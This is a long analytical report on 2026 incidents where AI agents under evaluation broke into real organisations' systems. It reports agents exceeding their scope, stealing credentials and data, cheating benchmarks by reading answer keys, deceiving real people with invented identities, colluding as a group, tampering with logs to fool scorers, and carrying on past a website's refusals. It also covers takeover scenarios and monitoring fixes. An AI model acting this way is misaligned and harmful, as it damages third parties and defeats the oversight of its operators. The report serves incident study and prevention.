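Anthropic also tested newer models in a simulated version of the exercise, where the only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in an ordinary test. The gap between the models is better evidence of improvement than the July comparison.

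### The fourth incident

The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable by changing a network setting. It correctly identified the task as now impossible and tried to abort, but a fault in Anthropic's test software kept the command from working. It tried to abort seven more times during the run.

Because it could not stop, the model began to explore and found the same route to the internet that the research model found in the third incident. The route had therefore existed for months before anyone noticed it.

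The model got into a machine belonging to an outside party, found a password in a file and used it to gain administrator access. It collected more credentials, changed settings to make the system easier to access, and read one person's personal information. The run ended when it used up its computing allowance.

This model never described its surroundings as a simulation. In 87% of its reasoning passages it treated the systems it was attacking as part of the exercise, and in only about 1% did it consider that they might belong to someone unrelated. Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than the others, largely because the model tried to quit, and has studied it less closely. The research model's replays suggest that a working exit command might well have prevented the intrusion.

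### OpenAI, Meta and Google

Anthropic published far more about its cases than the other three developers did about theirs. OpenAI (2026) described its case in a few paragraphs of a 4 August statement that also covered a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute. Irregular had told the company on 29 July that OpenAI models had reached the internet from a test that was supposed to be isolated.

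In one test, the fictional target's name matched a real website's address. The model mistook the website for part of the exercise and broke in through what appeared to be a basic weakness. According to Irregular's investigation, the model also found and used credentials for operating the site. Irregular had found no impact beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still under way. OpenAI named neither the website nor the model.

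According to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, Meta confirmed that its evaluator's misconfiguration had given its model Muse Spark 1.1 internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness at another company, which Meta did not name. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that the model had also altered that company's internal environment. When ComplexDiscovery wrote in August, Meta had not confirmed the alteration or published a full report.

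Google's case became public last. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that Google's Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, and Google confirmed it on 18 September. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports a statement by Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering. According to the statement, Gemini used public information and guessed login details to enter three websites that it believed were part of the test. Google said that the model stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies, that the companies suffered no damage, and that Google did not regard the behaviour as misalignment.

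The Journal reported the details of each run. In one, Gemini tried passwords repeatedly until it got into a protected system. In the other two, it found credentials exposed in public repositories and used them to enter other companies' systems. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) adds that Gemini reportedly retrieved no information.

Google's description of a model that stopped and did no damage may well be accurate, but Anthropic's experience is a reason for caution. Anthropic's first account also relied on what the models had written about their beliefs, and closer study changed its assessment of all three original cases. Google describes no comparable replays in the statements that Xinhua and Sabin report.

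### Irregular's role

Irregular was formerly called Pattern Labs. ComplexDiscovery lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among its clients and reports that Irregular raised $80 million in September 2025. All four Anthropic incidents, the Meta and Google cases, and the OpenAI case disclosed on 4 August occurred in Irregular's environments. The company was not involved in the Hugging Face intrusion.

After Meta's disclosure, an Irregular spokesperson told BBC News that the case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already disclosed, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular blames "human oversight" for the clash of names, saying it had believed that its fictional company did not correspond to any real one. CTech, an Israeli technology news site, reports that Irregular traced the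 incident to a single scenario, which tested whether a model could help a malicious employee access sensitive data in a company's database.

Each of Anthropic's first three incidents involved a different scenario, so no single scenario can account for all the cases. All the cases share an open internet connection. A name clash explains the Opus 4.7 incident and the OpenAI case, and Sabin, citing the Journal, reports a name clash in the Google tests too.

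This raises the possibility that several developers' models attacked the same real company. During its attack, Opus 4.7 found user accounts that appeared to come from earlier players of the exercise. Anthropic suspects that other AI agents created them, but they may have been left over from Anthropic's own other runs. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has named the company in its case, so outsiders can't tell whether the two cases involve the same one.

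Irregular would not say who else was affected when Martin (2026) asked in early August for the article *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Only the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases were public at the time. A spokesperson said the company's investigation was continuing and that they could not "go into further details". The spokesperson added that there were "no current open issues", but declined to clarify whether "issues" meant faulty settings or undisclosed incidents. Irregular did not answer a follow-up question about whether it was looking for more incidents.

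Google's case was one of those still undisclosed. In September Irregular told Sabin that it had notified all "relevant labs" in late July. If so, it already knew about a fourth affected client when it declined to answer Martin. It may have owed that client confidentiality, but readers in August could not have known that the list was incomplete.

| Case | Access took place | Developer learned of it | Public learned of it |
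|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | 23–24 July, through its own review | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August, through its own review | 9 September |
| OpenAI | No date in its statement | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August |
| Meta | Unclear | Late July, according to Irregular | Early August |
| Google | May | Late July, according to Irregular | September |

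According to Irregular's dates, Google had known about the intrusions for roughly seven weeks when TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accused it in the headline of keeping them quiet "for months". Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, gives the same seven-week interval. The intrusions themselves were about four months old when TechSpot's article appeared.

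Martin also asked Irregular and the three developers whether any affected organisation was considering legal action, and whether law enforcement had contacted them. None responded to those questions.

### New rules for outside testers

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models after the July incidents. Until then, it had largely relied on the configuration of the test environment as its only layer of defence, and it had generally reviewed just a sample of test records afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the practices it now asks of every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards:

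- The test should run in a hardened sandbox, without internet access by default, and the tester should verify this before every evaluation.
- The tester should confirm that the task can be solved.
- The prompt should state which targets and actions are in scope and where the network boundary lies.
- A monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, alert a person if the model leaves the scope, and end the exercise.

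Anthropic also wants testers to phrase limits as instructions rather than as claims about the environment. The statement "You do not have internet access" was false in these tests, and several of the models treated it as evidence that whatever they reached must be simulated. The instruction "You should not access the internet" remains clear even when someone has left the connection open.

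## Cases from other testers, independent researchers and everyday use

Five cases differ from the hacking tests that developers ran themselves or gave to Irregular. In one, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, deliberately gave agents open internet access in July 2026, and some of them used it against real people. None of the five arose from a customer's everyday use of an AI product, although one, on an Australian government website, could easily be mistaken for it.

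### Unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing hacking skills. Each agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI kept the agents apart from its own systems but let them use the internet to download tools. It also switched off the developers' classifiers. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI wanted to measure what the models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have.

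Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions that AISI had not approved, in 10 of the 122 runs (about 8%). The breakdown by model is below. The count of nine runs for Mythos 5 is inferred from AISI's other figures.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

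These figures are a poor guide to how often a model would behave this way. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort. It also left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them, so the runs were not independent.

The most serious actions targeted an open-source software project. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, reproduces a diagram of them from AISI's technical report. The agent searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for words related to its exercise. It found a real project, which it seems to have wrongly connected with the task, and proposed a change containing malicious code.

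The agent then researched the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, and invented several identities to pressure them. It sent messages and files to real people and planted instructions where it thought other AI systems might follow them. When a member of the public warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer. A maintainer refused the change.

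AISI describes the attempts as unsuccessful and has found no evidence of real-world harm. But the person who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment to examine it, and according to the diagram, the agent apparently had access to that environment briefly. This person had presumably not agreed to let the agent in, so the entry would count as unauthorised access, even though the isolation worked.

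AISI's security team noticed the unsanctioned activity on the morning of 28 July, three days after it began, when general monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff ended all the runs within an hour. Nobody had been monitoring the evaluation itself with tools designed for that purpose. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

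#### What the agents had permission to do

The agents had permission to use the internet, but AISI's technical report acknowledges that they were not "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet", as quoted by Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI had not thought such instructions clearly necessary for models with alignment training.

Some prompts also contained a mistake that made the task appear solvable only by going outside its intended scope. This mistake can't fully explain the agents' behaviour, because they acted similarly in some runs that included the instructions needed for the intended solution.

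Willison finds the attacks "entirely unsurprising" because the agents had open internet access and no classifiers. AISI did not anticipate how far the agents would go. It had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. Willison's criticism seems fair about the hacking, but it is less obvious that anyone should have expected an agent to invent colleagues and argue with a maintainer. AISI had never before seen a model try to manipulate real people in this way.

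ComplexDiscovery classes the case as a failure of authorisation rather than containment. AISI likewise stresses that no agent broke out of its sandbox or attacked AISI's own systems. AISI is adding finer network controls to its cyber ranges, monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checks that the intended solution works. It also plans an independent review with METR.

### Kimi K3 and the answer key

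Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which means anyone can download and run it. Frontier Security, an American testing firm, ran the model on benchmark software that AISI published. ComplexDiscovery reports that the model copied the benchmark's files from GitHub and read the answer key instead of solving the task.

The sandbox blocked most of the internet. Frontier had set up an allowlist, a list of permitted connections, so that the agent could maintain its software packages, and this left GitHub reachable. Frontier clarified this on 8 August, after disclosing the case.

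This was probably not unauthorised access. The benchmark's files appear to have been public, in which case anyone could download them without a credential. Frontier's network rules also allowed the connection, though Frontier had meant it for another purpose. The agent went against the purpose of the test, and its score no longer measured its hacking ability.

Agents with much the same aim can differ in whether they gain unauthorised access. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were, like Kimi K3, trying to cheat on a benchmark, but they entered private systems, while Kimi K3 seems only to have downloaded public files.

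Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, told Bloomberg that Kimi K3 lacked guardrails that would have stopped the behaviour. The case is weak evidence of how Kimi K3 compares with other models, because it involved one model and one faulty list. Frontier sells model evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in how buyers judge the risk.

### Attempts on Epoch AI's website

*AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes three events in October 2026 that involved a company called Trajectory Labs. Agents probed Epoch's website and impersonated staff during a third-party alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. They did not access any private data.

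Like AISI's case, this one combined technical attempts with deception. The tests had different purposes, since this one was an alignment evaluation, which does not primarily measure how well a model can hack. By October, AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI had all published accounts of agents acting against outsiders during tests, so the danger was already well known.

As Epoch describes them, these were unsuccessful break-in attempts. They belong in a record of near misses, though the impersonation could have affected anyone who received the messages.

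### The WorkOS breach

WorkOS sells software that companies use to manage how people sign in to their products. On 30 October 2026 it discovered that somebody had taken customer records from an internal tool. It first attributed this to an AI-assisted attack, but within a week it said the cause was an accident in a researcher's test.

WorkOS's *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident*, published on 2 November, reported signs of an AI-assisted hacking framework. Its section "The rise of agentic attacks" referred readers to security companies' reports on how AI agents are used in intrusions. Two days later, Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, still grouped the breach with attacks by hackers.

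Between 3 and 5 November, a security researcher contacted WorkOS and accepted responsibility. The researcher had been running cybersecurity benchmarks with ARTEX, a framework for AI agents that look for security weaknesses. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident*, the agent was supposed to stay in an isolated environment but escaped, and its contact with WorkOS was unintended.

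The first explanation had been reasonable, since Zorz (2026) reports in *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* that people also use ARTEX to direct attacks.

#### What the agent took

The agent first entered the tool on 25 October and retrieved records in bulk on 30 October. Sales and customer-support staff used the tool to look up accounts. WorkOS lists the exposed information:

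- names, email addresses, phone numbers, job titles and employers of business contacts
- customers' account histories and information about sales
- summaries and excerpts from sales calls, support discussions and Slack conversations with customers
- information about how customers used WorkOS products

A few of the support messages also contained email addresses of the customers' own users. The company found no effect beyond its sales and support systems, and an independent forensics firm confirmed that finding.

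WorkOS acknowledges that its own security was partly to blame. The tool should not have been reachable from the internet, and it accepted a weak credential that developers had intended only for local use. It also did not limit how quickly a visitor could request records. Monitoring did not detect the first entry, and WorkOS learned of the breach only after the bulk retrieval had ended, when an employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system.

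As with the supplier's leaked password in the furniture example, these weaknesses don't make the access authorised.

#### How much of the new explanation is confirmed

The researcher gave WorkOS timestamps, details of requests and other traces of the activity. The company and the forensics firm matched them with WorkOS's logs, which is good evidence that the researcher's agent made the requests.

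It reveals much less about what the researcher intended. As Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026) points out, WorkOS is relaying the researcher's own account of an accidental escape. The researcher is also the source of the assurance that they deleted the data and shared it with nobody. Neither party has publicly explained how the agent got out. WorkOS's update also doesn't identify the model, describe the researcher's safeguards or give the number of customers affected.

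The researcher had a reason to call the breach an accident, and WorkOS had a reason to prefer an explanation that would reassure customers. These motives don't make the account false, and the researcher came forward voluntarily and handed over evidence when WorkOS had not publicly identified anyone, which counts in their favour.

WorkOS could see from its logs what an agent did, but not whether a person had chosen the company as a target. If the researcher had stayed silent, the case would probably still look like an ordinary attack. Some other breaches that companies attribute to hackers may have started as accidents, though nobody knows how many. A deliberate attack could also be mistaken for an accident if the attacker claimed that an agent had escaped.

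Bot Mutiny reports that on 3 November WorkOS itself began regularly using ARTEX to test its internet-facing systems.

### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, a government agency, runs the website, which holds aggregate figures, such as spending, and is separate from the systems that handle claims and personal records.

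The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the models "took actions we did not intend". They were searching for Australian statistics in an internal evaluation, not serving a user. The evaluation apparently tested their ability to find information, not to hack. A student or journalist might give an AI product much the same task.

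OpenAI has also discussed the breach in connection with training. Willison quotes an October report from the Australian parliament in which OpenAI's chief strategy officer described monitoring that the company had added since the breach. It lets staff stop training immediately if models use the internet in ways they should not. This safeguard came later and doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement that the Medicare agent was in an evaluation.

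The agent probably had permission to visit public sites, since looking up statistics normally requires some web access. On 18 June the portal repeatedly refused the agent's requests for data. The agent got round the refusals and gained access to the files. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, said that the information was "kept behind a fence that the AI agent effectively climbed over".

This case is clearer than some of the others because the agent carried on after the refusals from the owner's system. Opus 4.7 could at least infer that a company with the right name was part of its exercise.

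According to The Hacker News, the files were not particularly sensitive and are now public. Neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that the agent saw patient records. Services Australia also reported that the agent had written files to an internal server, which would go further than reading data, but investigators were still examining that claim in late September. OpenAI said its models' activity had involved several Australian government websites and services, but the government has described unauthorised access only at the Medicare portal.

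#### Twelve weeks before the owner knew

OpenAI found the activity itself, during a wider review of what it calls misaligned behaviour in training and evaluation. The notification was slow:

- **18 June:** The agent gets into the portal.
- **August:** OpenAI finds the activity.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia.
- **11 September:** Services Australia sees the email and starts checking that it is genuine.
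- **15 September:** Services Australia reports the incident to the Australian Cyber Security Centre.
- **24 September:** The government tells the public.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken far too long to tell the government and had done so in an unacceptable way. OpenAI said it had first checked what its models had accessed. Albanese said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted in a phone call that the company had not done well enough.

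The government set up a taskforce to review how Australia responds to AI-related cyber incidents. It also planned to take urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the case to the federal police. The portal went offline, and its data moved to other government platforms.

#### Other public websites

Agents also tried to get into public sources of data other than the Medicare portal. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) report three attempted hacks, against the University of New Mexico and the statistics site Data USA in late May, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 20–21 June. The last attempt came two days after the Medicare access. Cable and colleagues link at least some of the activity they studied to groups of agents that other researchers had attributed to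 OpenAI.

Agents have also used public websites in ways that are harder to classify. According to Willison, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found that OpenAI agents had edited its wikis, sent heavy traffic and tried unsuccessfully to exploit a note-taking tool. The attempted exploit was clearly an attempt to get in without permission. The edits are less clear because people can edit Wikipedia freely. However, the foundation called the automated activity unauthorised, and a website owner can allow the public to make edits without allowing every program to do so.

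Willison also quotes a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website. All the applications were incomplete, and the department did not process them. This appears to be misuse of a service without unauthorised access, because filling in a public form doesn't involve entering a closed system.

### Why "escaped a test" is too narrow

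Willison collects such cases under the label "accidental-cyberattacks", defining them as incidents in which an AI lab was testing a model's potential for cyberattacks and the model inadvertently attacked another organisation. This definition fits the cases that were public in July, but not several later ones. AISI is a government institute, the WorkOS agent belonged to an independent researcher, and the Medicare agent was looking up statistics.

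"Escape" is no better as a general description. It fits the WorkOS case, if the researcher's account is right, and the OpenAI agents that exploited a flaw to leave their sandboxes. It doesn't fit AISI's agents, which had permission to use the internet, or Kimi K3, which used a connection that Frontier had left open. The Medicare agent probably had permission to browse the web too. The OpenAI agent behind the September pause did escape, but nobody has reported that it entered a closed system.

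The difference affects which precautions would help. A sealed sandbox can prevent unauthorised access when an agent does not need the internet, but it would not have been practical for the Medicare evaluation if the task depended on live websites. The operator of such a task has to control what the agent does with its connection, for example by making it stop when a website refuses a request.

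## Three views of what kind of event this is

The precautions a person considers most urgent depend on what kind of event they think took place. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 took user data from a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. A test engineer might call this a faulty set-up, because an open connection and the similar names made it possible for the model to reach the company. An alignment researcher might call it misconduct by the model, because it carried on after recognising that the company was real. The company's security staff would probably call it a data breach.

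All three descriptions fit the facts. The people who use them mostly agree about what happened but disagree about which part matters most and who has to change something as a result.

### Operational failure

When Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents in July, it judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software and test set-up around the model. Anthropic added that the line between the two kinds of failure is not perfectly sharp.

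The prompt told the models to break into another machine and wrongly said the environment was offline. A model that believed the prompt would assume that any machine it could reach was part of the exercise, and Anthropic considers that belief arguably reasonable.

Anthropic also found no run in which a model pursued a goal of its own. The models kept working on the flag, and none copied itself elsewhere or deliberately tried to escape. In Anthropic's view, whether an action is aligned depends partly on what the model understands about its situation, since the same command can be harmless in a simulation and do real damage on the internet.

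If this is right, the remedies are fairly ordinary. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before a run, watching the logs during it and reading more of the transcripts afterwards could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Its review followed the model of a blameless postmortem, an engineering practice that looks for weaknesses in a process rather than people to blame. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* takes a similar view of all four incidents, stating that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out".

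#### Different failures, different remedies

The operational view allows different cases to have different faults. *For the General Counsel*, a briefing for company lawyers by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, compares the disclosures that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI made between 21 July and 4 August. It describes the incidents as three distinct failure modes and warns that treating them as one will lead to the wrong remedy.

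| Disclosure | What failed | Outsiders affected | Legal questions it raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Containment: a flaw let agents out of an environment meant to be isolated | Hugging Face, an identified company | Unauthorised-access law |
| Anthropic | Configuration: a misunderstanding with Irregular left the internet connected | Three organisations with no contract covering the tests | Unauthorised-access law; the effects of distributing a harmful package |
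| AISI | Neither: AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the classifiers | Members of the public, and GitHub | Breach of GitHub's terms; deceiving real people; attempted insertion of harmful code |

The incidents illustrate this warning. Repairing a flaw in a sandbox would not have helped AISI, whose agents had permission to go online. A clear statement of scope would probably have helped Anthropic, but OpenAI's agents already had an instruction to use only the specified weakness, and they spent days trying to get round that instruction.

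The briefing relies on information that was public by 5 August, three weeks before OpenAI and METR published their detailed reports. "Containment failure" now looks too narrow for the OpenAI case, since OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs and let the tests continue.

The three cases also have more in common than the table suggests. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a policy organisation, examined the same disclosures. It found that in all three cases the testers had switched off some safety classifiers, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. The two analyses are compatible. The agents reached outsiders by different routes, but live monitoring might have caught them in all three cases.

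#### Models that knew the target was real

A false belief can excuse a model only while the model holds it. In *Anthropic's Claude Kept Attacking After Recognizing Its Target Was Real*, Park argues that the operational framing doesn't fully explain why Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it knew was real.

Anthropic replied to this point in its original disclosure, saying that the models that kept going had assumed the real system was part of the challenge. On this account, Opus 4.7 correctly identified the system but was wrong to think it had permission to attack it. Anthropic's later replays give this reply some support, since an explicit prohibition from the operator always stopped the model. Even so, Opus 4.7 seems not to have considered who had given it permission until researchers pressed it.

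When Anthropic revised its assessment in September, it described two recurring alignment problems, which varied in severity across the incidents:

- "biased reasoning", a tendency to disregard or misinterpret evidence that the internet was real
- "recklessness", a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task

According to TechSpot, the company still spoke of a "failure of operational security" but said that its models are not "perfectly aligned". So the best-known holder of the operational view now holds a mixed one. The mixed view seems right, because the faulty set-up explains how the models got onto the internet but much less of what they did to the companies they found there.

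### Model misconduct

OpenAI wrote that its models "took actions that were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". This criterion compares a model's actions with the purpose of its task, whereas Anthropic asked in July whether a model had a goal of its own. An agent whose only goal is to pass a test can still be misaligned in OpenAI's sense if the people who set the test would have forbidden its methods.

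IST reasons in much the same way. It accepts that the agents were trying to complete their tasks, or to appear to, and had no broader aim. It still places the cases at Level 2 on its scale for loss of control, which runs from Level 0 (normal operation) to Level 5 (fundamental compromise of control). Incidents reach Level 2 when the behaviour moves from tests to real systems and several pieces of evidence point to the same warning sign, which in these cases was agents taking resources without authorisation.

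IST also describes an earlier OpenAI case in which the conflict with instructions is unusually clear. An internal model was instructed to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, and nobody had misinformed it about where they should go. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could propose a code change publicly on GitHub instead.

#### Agents that put the group first

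OpenAI names four patterns of misalignment behind the Hugging Face intrusion: cheating for reward, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. The last pattern is the hardest to reconcile with the view that the agents were only doing their assigned task. Some agents stopped considering what would help with their own task and began collecting access and credentials for the group. One wrote, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary."

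METR found more evidence of this when it classified 100 agents' reasons for joining the attack. Of these agents, 66 showed a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 wanted to help their peers or strengthen the group. These categories overlap.

Some of the agents that risked their own runs for the group had to be persuaded. A coordinating agent appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little computing budget left and talked them into trying experiments that might end their runs. One reluctant agent wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but then decided to honour its commitment because the result would be valuable to many others. METR isn't certain that it ran the experiment. An agent that only wanted a good score on its own task would have had little reason to consider running it.

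The investigators also found that at least 20% of the agents in their transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions. In the cases METR saw, the purpose was to fool the automated scorer. Reasoning about avoiding detection by people was rare and weak, although METR's scans could have missed stronger examples. This makes the agents look less like conspirators against their developer, but such tampering could still mislead people, who rely on the same kind of record to investigate incidents.

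#### How large a warning

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, went further in a personal essay published the same week as the joint report. Cotra wrote that the intrusion felt more than 50% of the way from the publicly known reward hacks of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In those earlier hacks, a single agent typically altered a test or opened an answer file.

Cotra is extrapolating from earlier cases. The agents in July were far more numerous and cooperative than those in earlier cases, and their projects were more ambitious. Cotra thinks another jump of this size could lead agents to maintain a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company, and expects leading models to be capable of this within about six months. The agents might then disable the systems meant to detect the operation and draw in newer models. They could gain control of the company as its staff handed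 over more work, and eventually power over governments that had come to depend on the same models.

Cotra also said in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra* that this "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". One reason is that later agents might hide their tracks better.

The change from single agents cheating to hundreds of agents cooperating is well documented. The 50% figure is much less well supported, because nobody has defined the scale on which it is the halfway point, and several of the later steps have never happened. The joint investigation can't settle the question either, because METR had agreed not to examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

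A month earlier, Nate Soares, who directs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had called the intrusion "a warning shot to not make them smarter", which would probably require global collaboration (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called it a "wake-up call". Both were reacting to OpenAI's first short statement, before anyone outside the company knew about the message board.

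OpenAI also adopted the phrase in August, but drew a milder conclusion than Soares, who sees the warning as a reason to stop making the models more intelligent. OpenAI wants stronger safeguards, monitoring and alignment training, and would slow the growth of its models' abilities when those measures fall behind.

#### What a hacking test can reveal about products

Sceptics reply that the outcome should not have been very surprising, because OpenAI gave capable models a hacking task and turned off some of their safeguards. Ortutay and colleagues also quote John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who pointed out that OpenAI was preparing for a stock market listing. Thickstun said that when the company describes its models as dangerous, investors take it to mean that they are powerful.

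OpenAI's commercial motive is a good reason to be careful with how it describes the intrusion. But the evidence that the intrusion happened doesn't rest on OpenAI's account alone, since Hugging Face had disclosed it before OpenAI mentioned it.

The point about test conditions is more serious, and much of the case for it comes from OpenAI. In its technical report, OpenAI says that the test settings were "not reflective of OpenAI's production environments" and, alongside its admission of misalignment, describes the models' actions as a by-product of trying to solve the evaluations. METR agrees that the benchmark contributed. The benchmark's tasks involved existing software, so agents that were stuck often thought of looking online for other versions or for instructions. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's instructions and software could cut attacks more than a hundredfold, which supports the same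 point.

The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Hugging Face Incident* considers several such readings, including ones that blame the missing guardrails or a badly built test. It concludes that the event was a misaligned AI going rogue, and that attempts to play it down as something else miss the point.

A better reply is that a filter that blocks an attack doesn't change what the model was trying to do, so switching the filter off may reveal a tendency that was already there. Another is that, as METR understands it, the research model was not a "helpful-only" version, which would lack the usual safety training, and was not built to demonstrate dangerous behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, is a public model.

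Not every case involved a hacking task. The OpenAI agent that used a stranger's credential in May was looking for a missing protein file, and the agent that got into the Medicare portal was looking up statistics. These cases are less dramatic than the July intrusion but better evidence on this point.

The hundredfold reduction still matters because a change of instructions, unlike a filter, can alter what a model attempts. The July intrusion is therefore poor evidence of how often a product will break into someone's systems, though it is good evidence that these models can do so without being told to, at least when they are stuck on a task and can keep trying.

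### A breach like any other

Hugging Face had to shut out the intruders and work out what they had reached before it knew whose agents they were. It also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to Lowenstein Sandler. For a system owner in this position, the event is the unauthorised entry, because the owner has to replace the same passwords whether or not the intruder believed it was in a simulation.

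According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), the defenders were worse off than usual, partly because they worked under restrictions that OpenAI had removed for the attacking model. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

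On this view, the operator is responsible for what its agent does. Shumaker's *9 Insidious Ways that AI Agents Increase Your Risk*, another law firm's guide, says businesses remain responsible for the tasks they delegate to an agent. Lowenstein Sandler likewise sees the three disclosures as a familiar legal situation in which an actor working under someone's authority did something to a third party. Public authorities have begun to respond in a similar way. IST reports that a group of state attorneys general instructed OpenAI to preserve its records, and that a congressional subcommittee on cybersecurity asked the company for a briefing.

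An advantage of this view is that the victim can get help without anyone first settling what the model believed. It also treats victims alike, because a company faces much the same work after an agent copies its customer records, whether the agent came from a large developer, a government institute or a lone researcher.

#### Harm without malicious intent

Someone can be responsible for an agent's actions without being guilty of a crime. Mishcon de Reya describes the Hugging Face intrusion as harm without malicious intent. The models were pursuing a legitimate testing goal, but they entered Hugging Face's systems and took information.

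In the United States, Mishcon de Reya thinks that such conduct would probably fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, if a human had carried it out. Applying the law is difficult because no individual directed the agents. In the United Kingdom, the firm sees no sign of the intent that the main Computer Misuse Act offence requires.

In both countries, then, the analysis turns on the people behind the agent. Lawyers distinguish several states of mind that such a person might have had:

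- Intention: the person meant the agent to get into the system.
- Knowledge: the person knew that the access was unauthorised.
- Recklessness: the person saw a risk that the agent would break in and unreasonably took it.
- Negligence: the person took less care than a reasonable operator would have, perhaps without noticing the risk at all.

Someone who sends an agent to rob a company acts with intent and knowledge. If the operators in the reported cases were at fault, recklessness or negligence would be the more natural charge, and Mishcon de Reya finds British law less straightforward there. It sees a possible gap in the law and raises the question of whether it should be an offence to recklessly or negligently release a system capable of causing real harm by hacking.

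The operators would not all be in the same position under such a law. Anthropic believed that its test machines were offline. OpenAI's responders had traced suspicious activity to a hacking evaluation in June and advised that it could continue. AISI knew that its agents were online and had accepted the risk. These facts do not establish that any operator was reckless or negligent, which would depend on what a reasonable tester would have done at the time.

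That standard is likely to rise. Mishcon de Reya expects the next organisation in OpenAI's position to find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the consequences. The same reasoning already applies to the tests that reached Epoch AI and WorkOS in October, because that was three months after the first disclosures.

The agent's awareness matters less in this analysis than in the debate about misconduct. Lowenstein Sandler says that it may affect how investigators judge foreseeability and the adequacy of supervision, but that it doesn't by itself settle any legal question of intent. If an agent writes "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning, that doesn't mean its operator had a guilty mind, but the operator could have read the warning, which may matter if someone later asks whether the operator was paying enough attention.

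#### Intruders without the usual motives

Security categories built around a human attacker's motives can mislead someone investigating these incidents into looking for a thief, a spy or a disgruntled customer. Mythos 5 had not chosen the security company it entered, and the agents that entered Hugging Face were mostly trying to learn about a scorer that Hugging Face didn't run. Mishcon de Reya itself argues that organisations can no longer assume that an intelligent adversary is human.

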